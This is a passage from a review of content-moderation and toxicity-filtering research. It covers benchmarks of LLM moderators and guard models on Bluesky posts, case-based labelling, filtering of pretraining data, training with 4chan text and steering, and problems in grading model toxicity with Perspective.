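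Relabelling can be slow. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) report in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* that policy staff at Meta label a few hundred examples and then spend a couple of months training expert reviewers, who produce a few hundred labels a week. Getting from a few hundred labels to a few thousand usually takes several months and costs at least ten times as much.

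Trained classifiers may eventually need fewer labeled examples. Liu and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and is rewarded for good ones. Training this way on a few hundred examples often matched or beat ordinary training on tens of thousands. But when they rewarded only correct verdicts, the model's explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, so they also had to reward the quality of its reasoning.

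Editing a prompt takes minutes, but the model may not follow the edit, as Chance and Chang found when they gave models explicit definitions of reclaimed slurs.

### ModerationBench

Majumdar and colleagues built a benchmark, ModerationBench, to compare several of these designs. They labelled 4,000 Bluesky posts by hand, including any images, in four groups of 1,000.

| Group | How the researchers chose the posts | Share that broke the policy |
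|---|---|---|
| Random | At random from all posts | 2.7% |
| Moderated | Posts that Bluesky had labelled, spread evenly over nine labels | 83.7% |
| Near-moderated | Unlabelled posts that most resembled the moderated ones | 34.6% |
| Safe | Posts from verified organisations, such as news media and governments | 0% |

The random posts are the most realistic test. The table shows how a selection of systems did on them.

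| System | Guidance | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Full written policy | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Ten typical past cases per label | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 4 | Full written policy | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Qwen 3.5 | Full written policy | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Bluesky's policy | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Full written policy | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
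| Llama Guard 4 | Bluesky's policy | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Bluesky's own system | – | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Its own categories | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.14 |

On the moderated posts, Gemini, Gemma, Qwen and GPT all reached an F1 of 0.92 with the full policy, but a program that flagged every post would have scored 0.91. On the near-moderated posts, the four models scored between 0.77 and 0.83. Bluesky's system scored zero there because the researchers had picked only posts that it had not moderated. None of the four models flagged any safe posts.

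The scores on the random posts rest on very few violations. The researchers found 27, but the published recall figures fit a total of 24. Assuming 24, Gemini and Gemma each caught 16 violations with the full policy, and Gemini scored higher because it wrongly flagged about 13 posts, compared with Gemma's 22. Bluesky's system caught three violations, and its gap from the other two is too large to be luck. The order of the leading models could easily change with another thousand posts, because catching 16 out of 24 is compatible with a true recall anywhere from about 47% to 82%.

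The reference labels are also uncertain. Two of the researchers labelled every post, and a third settled the disputes that remained after discussion. No professional moderators took part. The two labellers' kappa over all 4,000 posts was 0.81, but they initially disagreed about 31 of the random posts, more than the number of violations they eventually found. If each had at first flagged about 3% of the random posts, kappa for this group would be only about 0.47.

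The score of 0.22 isn't a fair measure of how well an older text classifier would do either, because the automated part of Bluesky's system scores images, while human moderators apply the labels for rude, intolerant and threatening posts. The moderators also followed their own rules rather than the researchers' labelling guide.

ModerationBench's main limitation for measuring toxicity is its mix of categories. Six of the nine labels cover pornography, other sexual images, sexual cartoons, nudity, gore and self-harm. Only "rude", "intolerant" and "threat" concern toxicity, and most of the labellers' disagreements involved these three. A model could get much of its F1 score from recognising pornography and still judge insults poorly. The labellers and models also judged each post without the surrounding conversation, so the benchmark can't show whether a model would understand "Keep the hell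 out" as the answer to a question.

### Why detailed rules reduced flagging

When the models received only a short description of each label, they flagged far more posts than the human labellers did. Adding detailed rules roughly halved the flagging rate and raised F1 by up to 25%.

The likely reason is that the detailed rules contain exceptions. The short description of "rude" covers crude language, so a model that applies it literally will flag "You look fucking gorgeous". The detailed rules exempt crude language that doesn't attack a person or group, as well as harsh but substantive criticism. They also exempt exaggeration and dark humour from the ban on threats. Since nearly all posts are innocent, an exception that prevents a common false alarm can raise precision considerably.

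The rules the models cited fit this explanation. Majumdar and colleagues asked Gemma and Qwen to quote the rules behind their decisions. When Gemma labeled a post rude and Qwen labeled it safe, Gemma tended to quote the definition and Qwen the exceptions.

Some of the improvement may be specific to this test. Like the detailed rules, the labellers' guide treated untargeted swearing as safe and covered figurative violence, so the rules described how the labellers had decided similar cases. A policy prompt is meant to do this, but a site with different exceptions would have to write its own. Bluesky doesn't publish the rules its human moderators use. The researchers had the language model Claude draft detailed rules from the documentation of Bluesky's image-scanning service, and added phrases from the platform's transparency report.

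Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction*, provide independent evidence that fuller rules help. They changed only the policy in the model's prompt, comparing one-sentence definitions with longer rules that a language model had drafted from web searches. The longer rules raised average F1 over five categories, including hate and harassment, from 0.75 to 0.79 with one small model and from 0.81 to 0.83 with another.

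In a second test, on advertisements, rules written by the company's experts did best overall. The difference was greatest for financial claims, where the expert rules had an F1 of 0.83, compared with 0.60 for the drafted rules. Public sources can supply common exceptions but not a company's own decisions.

Even detailed rules leave room for judgement. Majumdar and colleagues had two people review the posts that one model classified as rude and the other as safe. The reviewers agreed on which decision was better in only 40% of cases.

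### Guard models

Llama Guard's F1 on the random posts was 0.14, partly because it was applying its own categories instead of Bluesky's. When the researchers gave it Bluesky's policy, its score rose only to 0.24, well below the 0.44 of Llama 4 Scout, the general-purpose model it was made from. Training on one set of categories may have made Llama Guard less able to follow another. Scout is also a much larger model, which could explain part of the gap.

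Llama Guard also raised many false alarms. It flagged 15% of posts from news media, governments and other verified organisations when using its own categories, and 4.5% when using Bluesky's policy.

Shieldstral, a small guard model designed to accept any policy, did no better. It flagged 34% of the random posts and had an F1 of 0.13, against 0.35 for a general-purpose Mistral model. This may be partly because the researchers asked it ten separate questions about each post, one per label, and counted the post as a violation if any score reached 0.5. If it wrongly flagged 4% of harmless posts on each question, and the errors were independent, it would flag about a third of harmless posts at least once. A higher threshold might have improved its F1.

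These models were built to protect chatbots, and they do better on that task. Nemotron's average F1 on prompts was 0.85 across three text-safety tests, compared with 0.89 for Qwen3Guard, a guard model that reads only text. When NVIDIA's researchers supplied custom policies, Nemotron averaged 0.85 and its best competitor 0.83. Nemotron is also small and fast, taking about 33 milliseconds to check a text against a custom policy.

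Asking Nemotron to reason before answering did not reliably help. Its F1 rose from 0.72 to 0.83 in a scenario about games but fell from 0.86 to 0.73 in one about films. The custom policies covered subjects such as finance and tax as well as safety, so Nemotron's average across them is weak evidence of how well it would apply a forum's rule on insults.

### gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI has trained general-purpose models to apply whatever policy they are given. Its report *Performance and baseline evaluations* (2025) compares two such models, both called gpt-oss-safeguard and free for anyone to download, with the gpt-oss models they came from. The report also tests Safety Reasoner, a similar model that OpenAI uses internally.

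In the harder test, each model had to classify a text under several policies at once. An answer counted as correct only if every label was right. The other test, ToxicChat, consists of messages that people sent to an open-source chatbot.

| Model | All policies right | F1 on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 0.813 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 0.793 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 0.799 |
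| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 0.810 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 0.767 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 0.759 |

An overall accuracy of 46.3% can reflect much higher accuracy on each policy. If there were five policies and errors on them were independent, a model that was right about 86% of the time on each would get all five right 46% of the time. The gains from training to follow policies are more informative. Training added 12 to 14 percentage points here but only 0.03 to 0.04 to F1 on ToxicChat, which used one short prompt. It seems to help most when a model has to keep several sets of rules apart.

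OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, so a dedicated classifier may be worth training for an important rule that rarely changes. OpenAI also warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's written reasoning may misstate the policy it is supposed to apply. A site should be cautious about sending that reasoning to a user as the explanation for a removal.

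### Judging by past decisions

Majumdar and colleagues also tried guiding models with examples instead of detailed rules. Each prompt contained short label descriptions, ten posts per label that Bluesky had already moderated, and ten safe posts. Typical examples of each label worked best and brought Gemini's F1 to 0.59. Performance fell sharply when the examples were the ones most similar to the post under review, because the models then flagged too many posts, especially as rude.

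Gemini scored almost the same with typical examples as with written rules, but the longer prompts cost 2.7 times as much. Wu and colleagues found that six randomly chosen examples gave worse results than a one-sentence definition, with average F1 falling from 0.75 to 0.71 for one model and from 0.81 to 0.74 for the other.

*Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes CaseLaw, a system that labels a post according to the labels of similar past cases. Most of the researchers work for the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu. A model first reduces each post to a short record containing its main claim, its topic and the phrases most likely to break a rule. A second model turns the record into a list of numbers, which the system uses to find the 16 most similar cases in a library of 40,000. Each case counts as a vote for its own label if it is similar enough to the new post, and the required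 similarity varies between cases. If no case qualifies, a person reviews the post.

The following example has invented numbers and only four cases.

| Past case | Similarity to the new post | Similarity needed to vote | Label | Votes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.91 | 0.85 | High risk | Yes |
| B | 0.88 | 0.90 | High risk | No |
| C | 0.86 | 0.80 | Safe | Yes |
| D | 0.84 | 0.80 | Safe | Yes |

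The new post is classified as safe by two votes to one. If the platform changes its policy and relabels case C as high risk, the post becomes high risk by two votes to one, with no retraining.

Lu and colleagues tested CaseLaw on 50,000 posts about hostility between men and women, which 20 expert moderators had sorted into four levels of risk. A policy change altered the labels of 10,000 of them. CaseLaw's precision, averaged over the four levels, fell only from 84.6% to 82.9%, and its recall from 83.9% to 82.8%. A fine-tuned classifier's precision and recall both fell from about 77% to about 65%.

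This comparison favours CaseLaw because its library received the new labels. A classifier that labelled 77% of posts correctly and kept applying the old policy would label little more than 62% correctly after a fifth of the labels changed. The fine-tuned classifier's accuracy therefore fell about as much as one would expect without retraining. A fairer test would give every system the same new labels and compare the time and money each needed to use them.

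CaseLaw also needs more human work than the term "training-free" suggests. The researchers trained the model that writes the records on 100,000 annotated posts, but only had to do this once. If the policy change affected the library in proportion, about 8,000 of its 40,000 cases needed new labels. The site that wants to exempt reclaimed slurs would need someone to find the old cases containing slurs and decide which uses were friendly.

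Relying on past decisions has an advantage in appeals, because a moderator can show a user the similar posts that led to a removal. But the system will also repeat old mistakes. If moderators used to remove harmless posts in African American English, those removals will count as votes against similar posts until someone corrects them. Lu and colleagues warn that many nearly identical cases can dominate a vote and multiply a single labelling error.

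### Disagreement between systems

Two sites that say they filter hate speech may treat the same sentence differently because they use different systems. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) tested seven systems on more than 1.3 million artificial sentences, which combined the names of 125 groups with hostile, neutral and positive phrases. The systems included Perspective, moderation services from OpenAI and Mistral, and general-purpose models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

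Average scores for the hostile sentences ranged from 0.51 for Perspective to 0.94 for Mistral's service. The standard deviation across the seven systems was above 0.2 for 98 of the 125 groups. Mistral's service gave attacks on "woke people" an average score of 0.94, while OpenAI's gave them 0.42.

These gaps overstate the disagreement about what to remove, because the scores aren't on a common scale. OpenAI's service appeared to flag text scoring above about 0.40 and Mistral's above about 0.63, so only OpenAI's would flag text that both scored at 0.5. Perspective's score estimates toxicity, not hate.

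Differences of scale can't explain the scores for positive sentences that contain a slur, such as "All [slur] are great people". When the slur was one for Black people, Claude's average scores were between 0.86 and 1.00, while those of OpenAI's service were between 0.02 and 0.14. Claude evidently treated the slur as hateful in itself, and OpenAI's service gave more weight to the friendly wording. Mistral's service scored positive sentences about members of the Ku Klux Klan above 0.99, and OpenAI's scored them 0.03. These systems seem to define hate speech differently, not just to have different error rates.

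Fasching and Lelkes left a definition out of their prompts to see which one each model would use by default. A site that supplies detailed rules may get more consistent labels across models. With Bluesky's full policy, Gemma and Qwen mostly gave the same label even to the moderated posts, where agreement was lowest (0.78 on a scale similar to kappa). The two studies used different models and very different texts, so we can't tell from them how much of this agreement came from the policy.

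### Results on representative posts

Test sets often contain a much higher share of abuse than real sites do. In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured the difference using 240,000 tweets drawn at random from a single day in September 2022, covering eight languages and four mainly English-speaking Twitter audiences. Three trained raters judged each tweet under detailed guidelines and, on average, found only 0.7% hateful.

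The researchers measured average precision, which summarises a classifier's precision across all levels of recall. A perfect ranking scores 100%, and a random one scores about the base rate. Across the models, languages and countries, the mean was 87.2% on HateCheck and 40% on academic datasets, but 9.4% on the random tweets.

The lower base rate could explain much of this fall. In *NaijaHate* (2024), a similar study of Nigeria, hate speech made up 0.16% of tweets, compared with 31% of the posts in English hate-speech datasets. The low figure is still the relevant one for a site, which has to work with its own base rate.

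The classifiers also confused hate speech with general abuse. On average, 32% of the 50 tweets that the best classifier ranked as most hateful were offensive but not hateful. The subjects covered by the training data seemed to matter more than the amount of data. Classifiers did better where the groups studied in academic datasets matched those that people attacked, while the number of labelled examples had no clear relation to performance. Political hatred was common on Twitter but rare in the datasets.

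Perspective often did best, scoring 38% on French tweets and 43% on Indian ones, but only 10% on English tweets overall. The two language models scored below 5% on English tweets. However, they were small models from 2024, with 8 billion parameters each, and were prompted only to judge whether a tweet was hateful, so their scores don't show how well a current model with a detailed policy would do. Gemini's F1 of 0.60 on Bluesky doesn't show how well such a model would do on hateful tweets either, because the Bluesky policy also covers pornography and gore.

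### Combining designs

Policy prompts can be expensive at scale. The full Bluesky policy has about 3,000 words, and Meta's has more than 26,000. Running Gemini over ModerationBench cost up to $49, or about 1.2 cents per post. At that price, checking the 1.14 billion posts that Majumdar and colleagues collected over ten months would cost about $14 million. Gemma, which a site can run on its own computers, processed about 49 posts a minute with the full policy.

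OpenAI reduces this cost by using small, fast classifiers to choose which content its Safety Reasoner should examine, but the slower model never receives content that the fast classifiers miss. Tonneau and colleagues found that reviewing the 10% of tweets with the highest scores would catch between 70% and 90% of hate speech for most languages and countries. If a policy-prompted model then detected two-thirds of the hateful tweets it received, the combined system would catch only 47% to 60% of hate speech. If only the top 1% of tweets were sent for review, most hate speech would never reach the second model.

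A site that expects its rules to change should probably start with a policy prompt and use a trained classifier only to reduce the number of posts it has to check. A dedicated classifier makes more sense when the rule is stable and there are plenty of good labels.

| Design | Evidence | Cost of changing the definition | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-category classifier | Mean average precision of 9.4% for hate speech on random tweets, in a test that included two small language models | New labels and retraining, which can take months | Applies the definition in its old labels, and confuses offensive posts with hateful ones |
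| Guard model | F1 of 0.13 to 0.24 on random Bluesky posts; about 0.85 on prompts to chatbots | A new policy in the prompt, though the model may not follow it; otherwise retraining | Flags too many ordinary posts |
| Policy prompt | F1 of up to 0.60 on random Bluesky posts | Editing the rules and testing the result; about a cent per post to run with Gemini | Flags too much when the rules lack exceptions, and may not follow an edit |
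| Past decisions | F1 of up to 0.59 on random Bluesky posts; precision and recall of about 83% after a policy change at Xiaohongshu | Relabelling the affected cases, perhaps 8,000 of 40,000 in the CaseLaw test | Repeats errors in earlier decisions |

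## Toxicity filters in the making and grading of language models

Websites use toxicity classifiers to screen posts before people read them. Developers of language models use similar classifiers on text they aren't screening for readers, such as old web pages collected for training. A page in a training set can affect people only through what the model later writes, which also depends on millions of other pages.

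Several ways of judging toxicity are therefore unavailable. There are no readers whose opinions or stress anyone could measure, and the forum whose norms once applied may have closed. The text's effect on its first readers is also a poor guide to what a model will do with it. An insult in a language its recipient couldn't read caused no stress, but a model could repeat it to someone who understands it. A reclaimed slur between friends was harmless, but in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) argue that models shouldn't produce such words, because a model has no identity and can't belong to the group that reclaimed them. The model may still need examples of friendly use to understand users who write that way.

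Nobody can appeal a removal, either, and people rarely know that a developer collected a page they wrote, let alone removed it. One mistaken removal hardly matters among hundreds of millions of pages, but repeated mistakes about the same groups or subjects do damage because the model then learns little about them.

### From web page to training set

Most language models begin with pretraining, in which they learn to predict the next word in a very large collection of text. Developers prepare this collection by downloading web pages, discarding those that aren't readable text in the right language, removing duplicates, and filtering what is left.

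*Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) sorts most toxicity filters into three kinds. Some block web addresses, some remove any page containing a word from a list, and some use a classifier to score each page and remove those above a threshold. Filters usually remove the whole page, so they can discard a long court judgment because it quotes one slur.

Classifiers also have trouble with long pages. Perspective scores only the first 501 characters of a text, so a developer who submitted a whole book would have judged it by its opening lines.

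The share of text that a toxicity threshold would remove depends on the collection. *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023) found that 4.14% of samples in a mixed collection had a Perspective score above 0.5. The share was 18% in one set of fiction books and 0.1% in a set of American medical research records.

### The C4 word list

The best-documented word filter is the one used to build C4, a public collection of English web pages gathered in April 2019. Its creators removed every page containing a word from a list first used to keep "bad" words out of a search engine's suggestions. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the collection without this filter to see what it had removed.

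The list reduced C4 from 395 million pages to 365 million, and from 198 billion tokens (words or parts of words) to 156 billion, removing about 8% of the pages but 21% of the text. The removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens, more than three times the average for the remaining pages, probably because a longer page has more chances to contain a listed word.

Only 31% of a sample of removed pages fell into groups that were mainly sexual. Other groups covered medicine, science, law and politics. Pages that mentioned sexual orientation were especially likely to be removed. In a small hand-checked sample of removed pages, 36% of those mentioning "gay" and 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" were not offensive or sexual.

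Dodge and colleagues also estimated each page's dialect from its vocabulary. The list removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in white-aligned English. They did not report how many of the removed pages in each dialect were harmless, so these rates don't measure false positives. African American English was already rare before filtering, at about 0.11% of pages (inferred from the 42% removal rate), and it made up only 0.07% of the pages that remained.

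### What classifier filters cost

A classifier can keep a court judgment that a word list would remove, but it makes its own errors on dialect and identity terms. Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind trained models with 1.4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on versions of C4 filtered with Perspective. Thresholds of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 left 85%, 57% and 22% of the pages. Only 0.6% of C4's pages scored 0.5 or more, so nearly everything the strictest filter removed scored below 0.5.

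The filtered models wrote less toxic text according to both Perspective and human raters. But they were worse at predicting text, which the researchers measured with the loss:

loss = average of −ln(probability given to the token that actually came next)

The strictest filter raised the loss by 0.17 on pages with a toxicity score below 0.1, which means the model typically gave the correct next token about 16% less probability than it would have without the filter. On pages scoring 0.5 or more, the loss rose by 0.9 and the probability fell by about 59%. Overall, the model predicted text about as well as an unfiltered model less than a third of its size.

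Filtering increased the models' loss more for some groups than for others. The unfiltered model predicted text about male and female actors equally well, but the filtered models did worse on text about women. Among four ethnic groups, text about Hispanic Americans was the easiest to predict before filtering and had the largest increase in loss afterward. Loss also rose more for tweets in African American English than for tweets in white-aligned English.

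Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found a similar pattern when they modified OpenAI's GPT-2 after pretraining. One method multiplied perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English, but by 4.3 on harmless tweets mentioning minority identities. Crowd workers also found that the modified models wrote worse continuations for prompts in African American English, often changing the subject.

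Xu and colleagues blame this problem on toxicity datasets in which raters labelled too much minority speech as toxic. If they are right, much of the problem comes from bad labels, and a better classifier could reduce it.

### Writing abuse and recognising it

Filtering with even a perfect classifier would involve a trade-off, because a model that has never seen abuse may not recognise it. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, measured this trade-off with 1.5-billion-parameter models. They started from C4 without the word-list filter, removed pages that scored above various Perspective thresholds, and trained a new model on each version. They also tried an inverse filter, which removed the least toxic pages.

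After pretraining, the researchers briefly trained each model on the tasks it would be tested on. The table shows average performance on question-answering tests unrelated to toxicity.

| Pages removed | Data kept | Change from no filter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Score above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2 |
| Score above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7 |
| Score above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2 |
| Score above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0 |
| Score above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7 |
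| Score below 0.06 (inverse filter) | 92% | +1.7 |

Heavy filtering produced models that wrote the least toxic text but were the worst at identifying toxicity. Models trained with the inverse filter did best on every test of toxicity identification. A company training a moderation model might therefore want to keep the toxic text that a chatbot's developer would filter out.

Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the fall in question-answering performance may come from having less training data. That can't be the whole explanation, since the inverse filter also removed data and performance rose. Part of the reason may be that toxic pages are often well written. In a second collection, books had the most profanity and sexual content of any source but also scored high for quality.

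### Adding 4chan on purpose

Before releasing a model, developers usually train it further after pretraining to follow instructions and avoid producing abuse, a stage called post-training. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* whether removing toxic text from the pretraining data still helps when the model also goes through post-training.

Researchers trained models with 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of C4, about 20 billion tokens, and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The 4chan posts made up 0% to 25% of the training text, in steps of five percentage points. The researchers trained two models at each level, with different random starting points.

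Before any intervention, the models wrote more toxic text as the share of 4chan text in their training data rose from 0% to 20%. They also became better at identifying toxic text, as in the earlier experiment by Longpre and colleagues.

The researchers then tried steering, which changes a model's internal numbers while it generates text. They first trained probes, simple classifiers that use those numbers to predict whether a text is toxic. Each probe gives a direction in the model's internal space that corresponds to toxicity. The researchers then shifted the numbers away from that direction at the 30 places where the probes worked best.

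The table compares the models trained with no 4chan data and with 10% 4chan data. The toxicity scores run from 0 to 100 and come from Perspective. ToxiGen is a set of prompts about 13 minority groups, and RealToxicityPrompts consists of sentence openings from the web. Loss on ordinary web text shows how much the steering damaged the model.

| Steering | 4chan share | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
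|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| None | 10% | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| Weak | 0% | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| Weak | 10% | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| Medium | 0% | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 |
| Medium | 10% | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| Strong | 0% | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| Strong | 10% | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

At every steering strength, the model trained on data that included 4chan was less toxic than the model trained without it. When 4chan made up more than 10% of the training data, toxicity after steering rose again but stayed below that of the model trained without 4chan.

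Comparing rows with similar losses is fairer than comparing rows with equal steering strengths, because medium and strong steering damaged the 4chan model more than the clean one. The 4chan model with medium steering had a loss of 2.85, close to the 2.88 of the clean model with strong steering. The 4chan model's toxicity was much lower on ToxiGen (8.19 against 19.82) but slightly higher on RealToxicityPrompts (14.28 against 13.33).

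The results are more persuasive for direct preference optimisation, a common post-training method that uses pairs of better and worse answers. On RealToxicityPrompts, toxicity after this training was 29.67 without 4chan, 13.02 with 10% and 15.97 with 20%, while the loss hardly differed. Ordinary training on example answers gave a much smaller benefit, from 28.00 to 25.78. Even prompting the models to avoid toxic content worked better after exposure to 4chan, with toxicity at 31.00 without it and 24.84 with 10%.

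#### The proposed mechanism

Li and colleagues base their explanation on superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so some features must overlap. If toxic text is rare in training, the direction that represents toxicity in the network may overlap heavily with the directions for unrelated ideas. Pushing the model away from toxicity then also disturbs those ideas. Training on more toxic examples could make the direction for toxicity more separate and easier to suppress.

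They measure the overlap of feature i, which they call entanglement, as:

E(i) = the largest value of |v(i) · v(j)| over all other features j

Each v is an arrow of length 1 pointing in a feature's direction. The result is 0 if the feature is at right angles to all the others, and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them. In a toy network with 12 features and four dimensions, rare features became much less entangled when the researchers added more examples of them.

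The evidence from the language models is less direct. Probes for toxicity were on average about one percentage point more accurate in the model trained on 25% 4chan data than in the one trained on none, and probes on more parts of that model were especially accurate. This shows that toxic and non-toxic text were easier to separate, but not that the direction for toxicity overlapped less with directions for other concepts.

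#### How far the result goes

The models were tiny by current standards. They scored between 31% and 33% on MMLU, a four-choice test of general knowledge where guessing would give 25%. Such weak models can't show whether training on 4chan data would harm more advanced abilities. Li and colleagues say that developers would have to find the best share of 4chan data for their own models by experiment.

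The study also used only Perspective to score the models' output. Steering might have taught the models to avoid words that Perspective recognises while leaving subtler abuse in place, and ruling this out would require human ratings. The study compared C4, from which the word list had already removed pages, with C4 plus a very abusive forum, so it did not test the effect of filtering the moderate amount of abuse on ordinary web pages.

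There is also the practical objection that anyone who downloads a model's weights can switch off steering. Without steering, the model trained on 10% 4chan data was the more toxic of the two. The case for including toxic text in training data is therefore stronger for a company that keeps its weights private than for one that publishes them.

*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) trained small models on text in which 3.39% of sentences were toxic or hateful. Removing those sentences significantly reduced the models' social bias and slightly harmed their performance. Removing the same number of harmless sentences harmed performance equally but reduced bias less. This supports filtering for a model used straight after pretraining, but it doesn't contradict Li and colleagues, who found a benefit from toxic training data only after prompting, steering or further training.

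Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, used a language model to rewrite the toxic text in a hate-speech dataset instead of removing it, then trained existing models further on the result. For GPT2-XL, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic fell from 54% to 18% on types of abuse that the rewriting had covered, but the model's writing became more repetitive. Rewriting may preserve information that removal would lose, but the experiment didn't test rewriting on a full pretraining collection.

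### Grading with RealToxicityPrompts

Developers need a way to measure toxic output so they can compare models or filters. For *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) took 100,000 sentences from web pages, 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's scale, and used the first half of each sentence as a prompt. A model writes 25 continuations of each prompt, each up to 20 tokens long, and Perspective scores them.

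The benchmark has two main measures. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among a prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one continuation scoring 0.5 or more. GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest model, had a toxicity probability of 87% on toxic prompts and 50% on non-toxic ones.

The 50% figure doesn't mean that half of GPT-3's continuations were toxic. If each continuation has the same chance p of scoring 0.5 or more, independently of the others, then:

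toxicity probability = 1 − (1 − p)^25

A p of only about 2.7% gives a result of 50%. The same arithmetic magnifies mistakes, so a model that never wrote anything toxic would have a toxicity probability of 22% if Perspective wrongly flagged 1% of its continuations.

Gehman and colleagues checked 100 of GPT-2's continuations by hand and agreed with Perspective on 80%, compared with 88% for text written by people. Some errors occur because generation stops after 20 tokens, which Welbl and colleagues note can cut a word short and leave "ass" at the end of a sentence.

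Developers soon tested their own models on the benchmark. The report on Google's *GLaM* (2021), for example, found that the toxicity of the model's continuations closely followed that of the prompts. Researchers still use the prompts. *Detoxification of Large Language Models through Output-layer Fusion with a Calibration Model* (2025) tested its method on 1,199 of the hardest ones.

### When the filter is also the judge

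A developer who uses Perspective both to filter training text and to grade the model can't detect mistakes that the two steps share. For example, a model might write 1,000 continuations, 30 of them abusive. If Perspective catches 20 of these and also flags 15 harmless sentences about gay people, it will report 35 toxic continuations.

The developer now uses the same classifier to filter the training text, and a new model trained on the filtered text stops writing anything of the kinds the classifier flags. The reported number falls from 35 to zero. But the new model still writes 10 abusive continuations of kinds the classifier misses, and it no longer writes the 15 harmless sentences that were flagged. A score of zero makes the filter look completely successful, although it reduced abuse by two-thirds, from 30 continuations to 10, and also removed harmless speech.

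Hartmann and colleagues found this circularity throughout the field, including in datasets labeled with Perspective. It was sometimes deliberate. Welbl and colleagues filtered with Perspective because it most closely matched the score they would use for evaluation, although they screened the model's output with a different classifier.

They also asked people to rate the results. These ratings confirmed that filtering had reduced toxicity, but after the strongest interventions, raters judged most continuations that scored above 0.75 to be non-toxic. For the most heavily filtered model, 30.2% of the continuations scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Lowering the scores further might have removed more harmless text than abuse.

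Replacing Perspective doesn't by itself solve the problem. Shao and colleagues used the open-source classifier Detoxify both to choose between rewritten texts and to grade the models trained on them. Using the same classifier twice probably explains only part of the improvement, since a version that skipped the selection step still reduced the chance of toxic output from 54% to 26%. But Detoxify also graded that version, so the results would not include any abuse it misses.

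### Scores that changed over time

Another problem is that Jigsaw's updates to Perspective changed the scores it gave to the same text. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored the RealToxicityPrompts dataset in February 2023 and reported 49% fewer toxic prompts, although their published counts, 21,744 before and 11,676 after, give a fall of 46%. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 went the other way.

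Many of the new scores were better. The score for "Semen Padang Football Club is an Indonesian professional football club" fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for "Are you developing an IoT product" fell from 0.78 to 0.02. But comparisons between models are still unfair if some have old scores and others have new ones.

The organisers of HELM, a public benchmark that then covered 37 language models, scored each model's text when they added the model and kept the result. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the saved text in April 2023, the share of toxic output changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank. One OpenAI model's share fell only from 10.7% to 9.0%, but it rose from 35th to 23rd place because many models had similar scores. The least toxic models kept roughly the same places.

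Research on reducing toxicity had the same weakness. When the same text from one recently published method was rescored, its expected maximum toxicity fell from 33.2% to 23.6%. A researcher who compared a new method's current score with the older method's published score could have reported an improvement that came entirely from Jigsaw's update. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend publishing the model's text and the date of scoring, and rescoring all of the text before comparing methods. Rescoring will require another classifier after Perspective closes.

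### What developers use instead

Some developers now filter training data with small classifiers that they can publish and run themselves. *Toxicity of the Commons* reports that the creators of Dolma, an open training collection, used two, one for hate and one for sexual or otherwise unsuitable content. Anyone can inspect a published classifier and apply the same version again.

For grading, Hartmann and colleagues discuss Detoxify, OpenAI's moderation service, and guard models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma. OpenAI's service is free, but its categories are fixed and the model behind its "latest" label can change, so it could repeat the problem of drifting scores. A small change to the policy in a guard model's prompt can also change the results. For new work, Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or classifiers with public weights and a fixed version. They also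 want researchers who use a language model as a judge to publish its settings and instructions.

Detoxify can be kept at a fixed version, but its training labels come from Jigsaw. A developer who filters with Perspective and grades with Detoxify is using two programs that share much the same definition of toxicity and many of the same raters' mistakes.

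## Why agreement with human labels does not validate a measure

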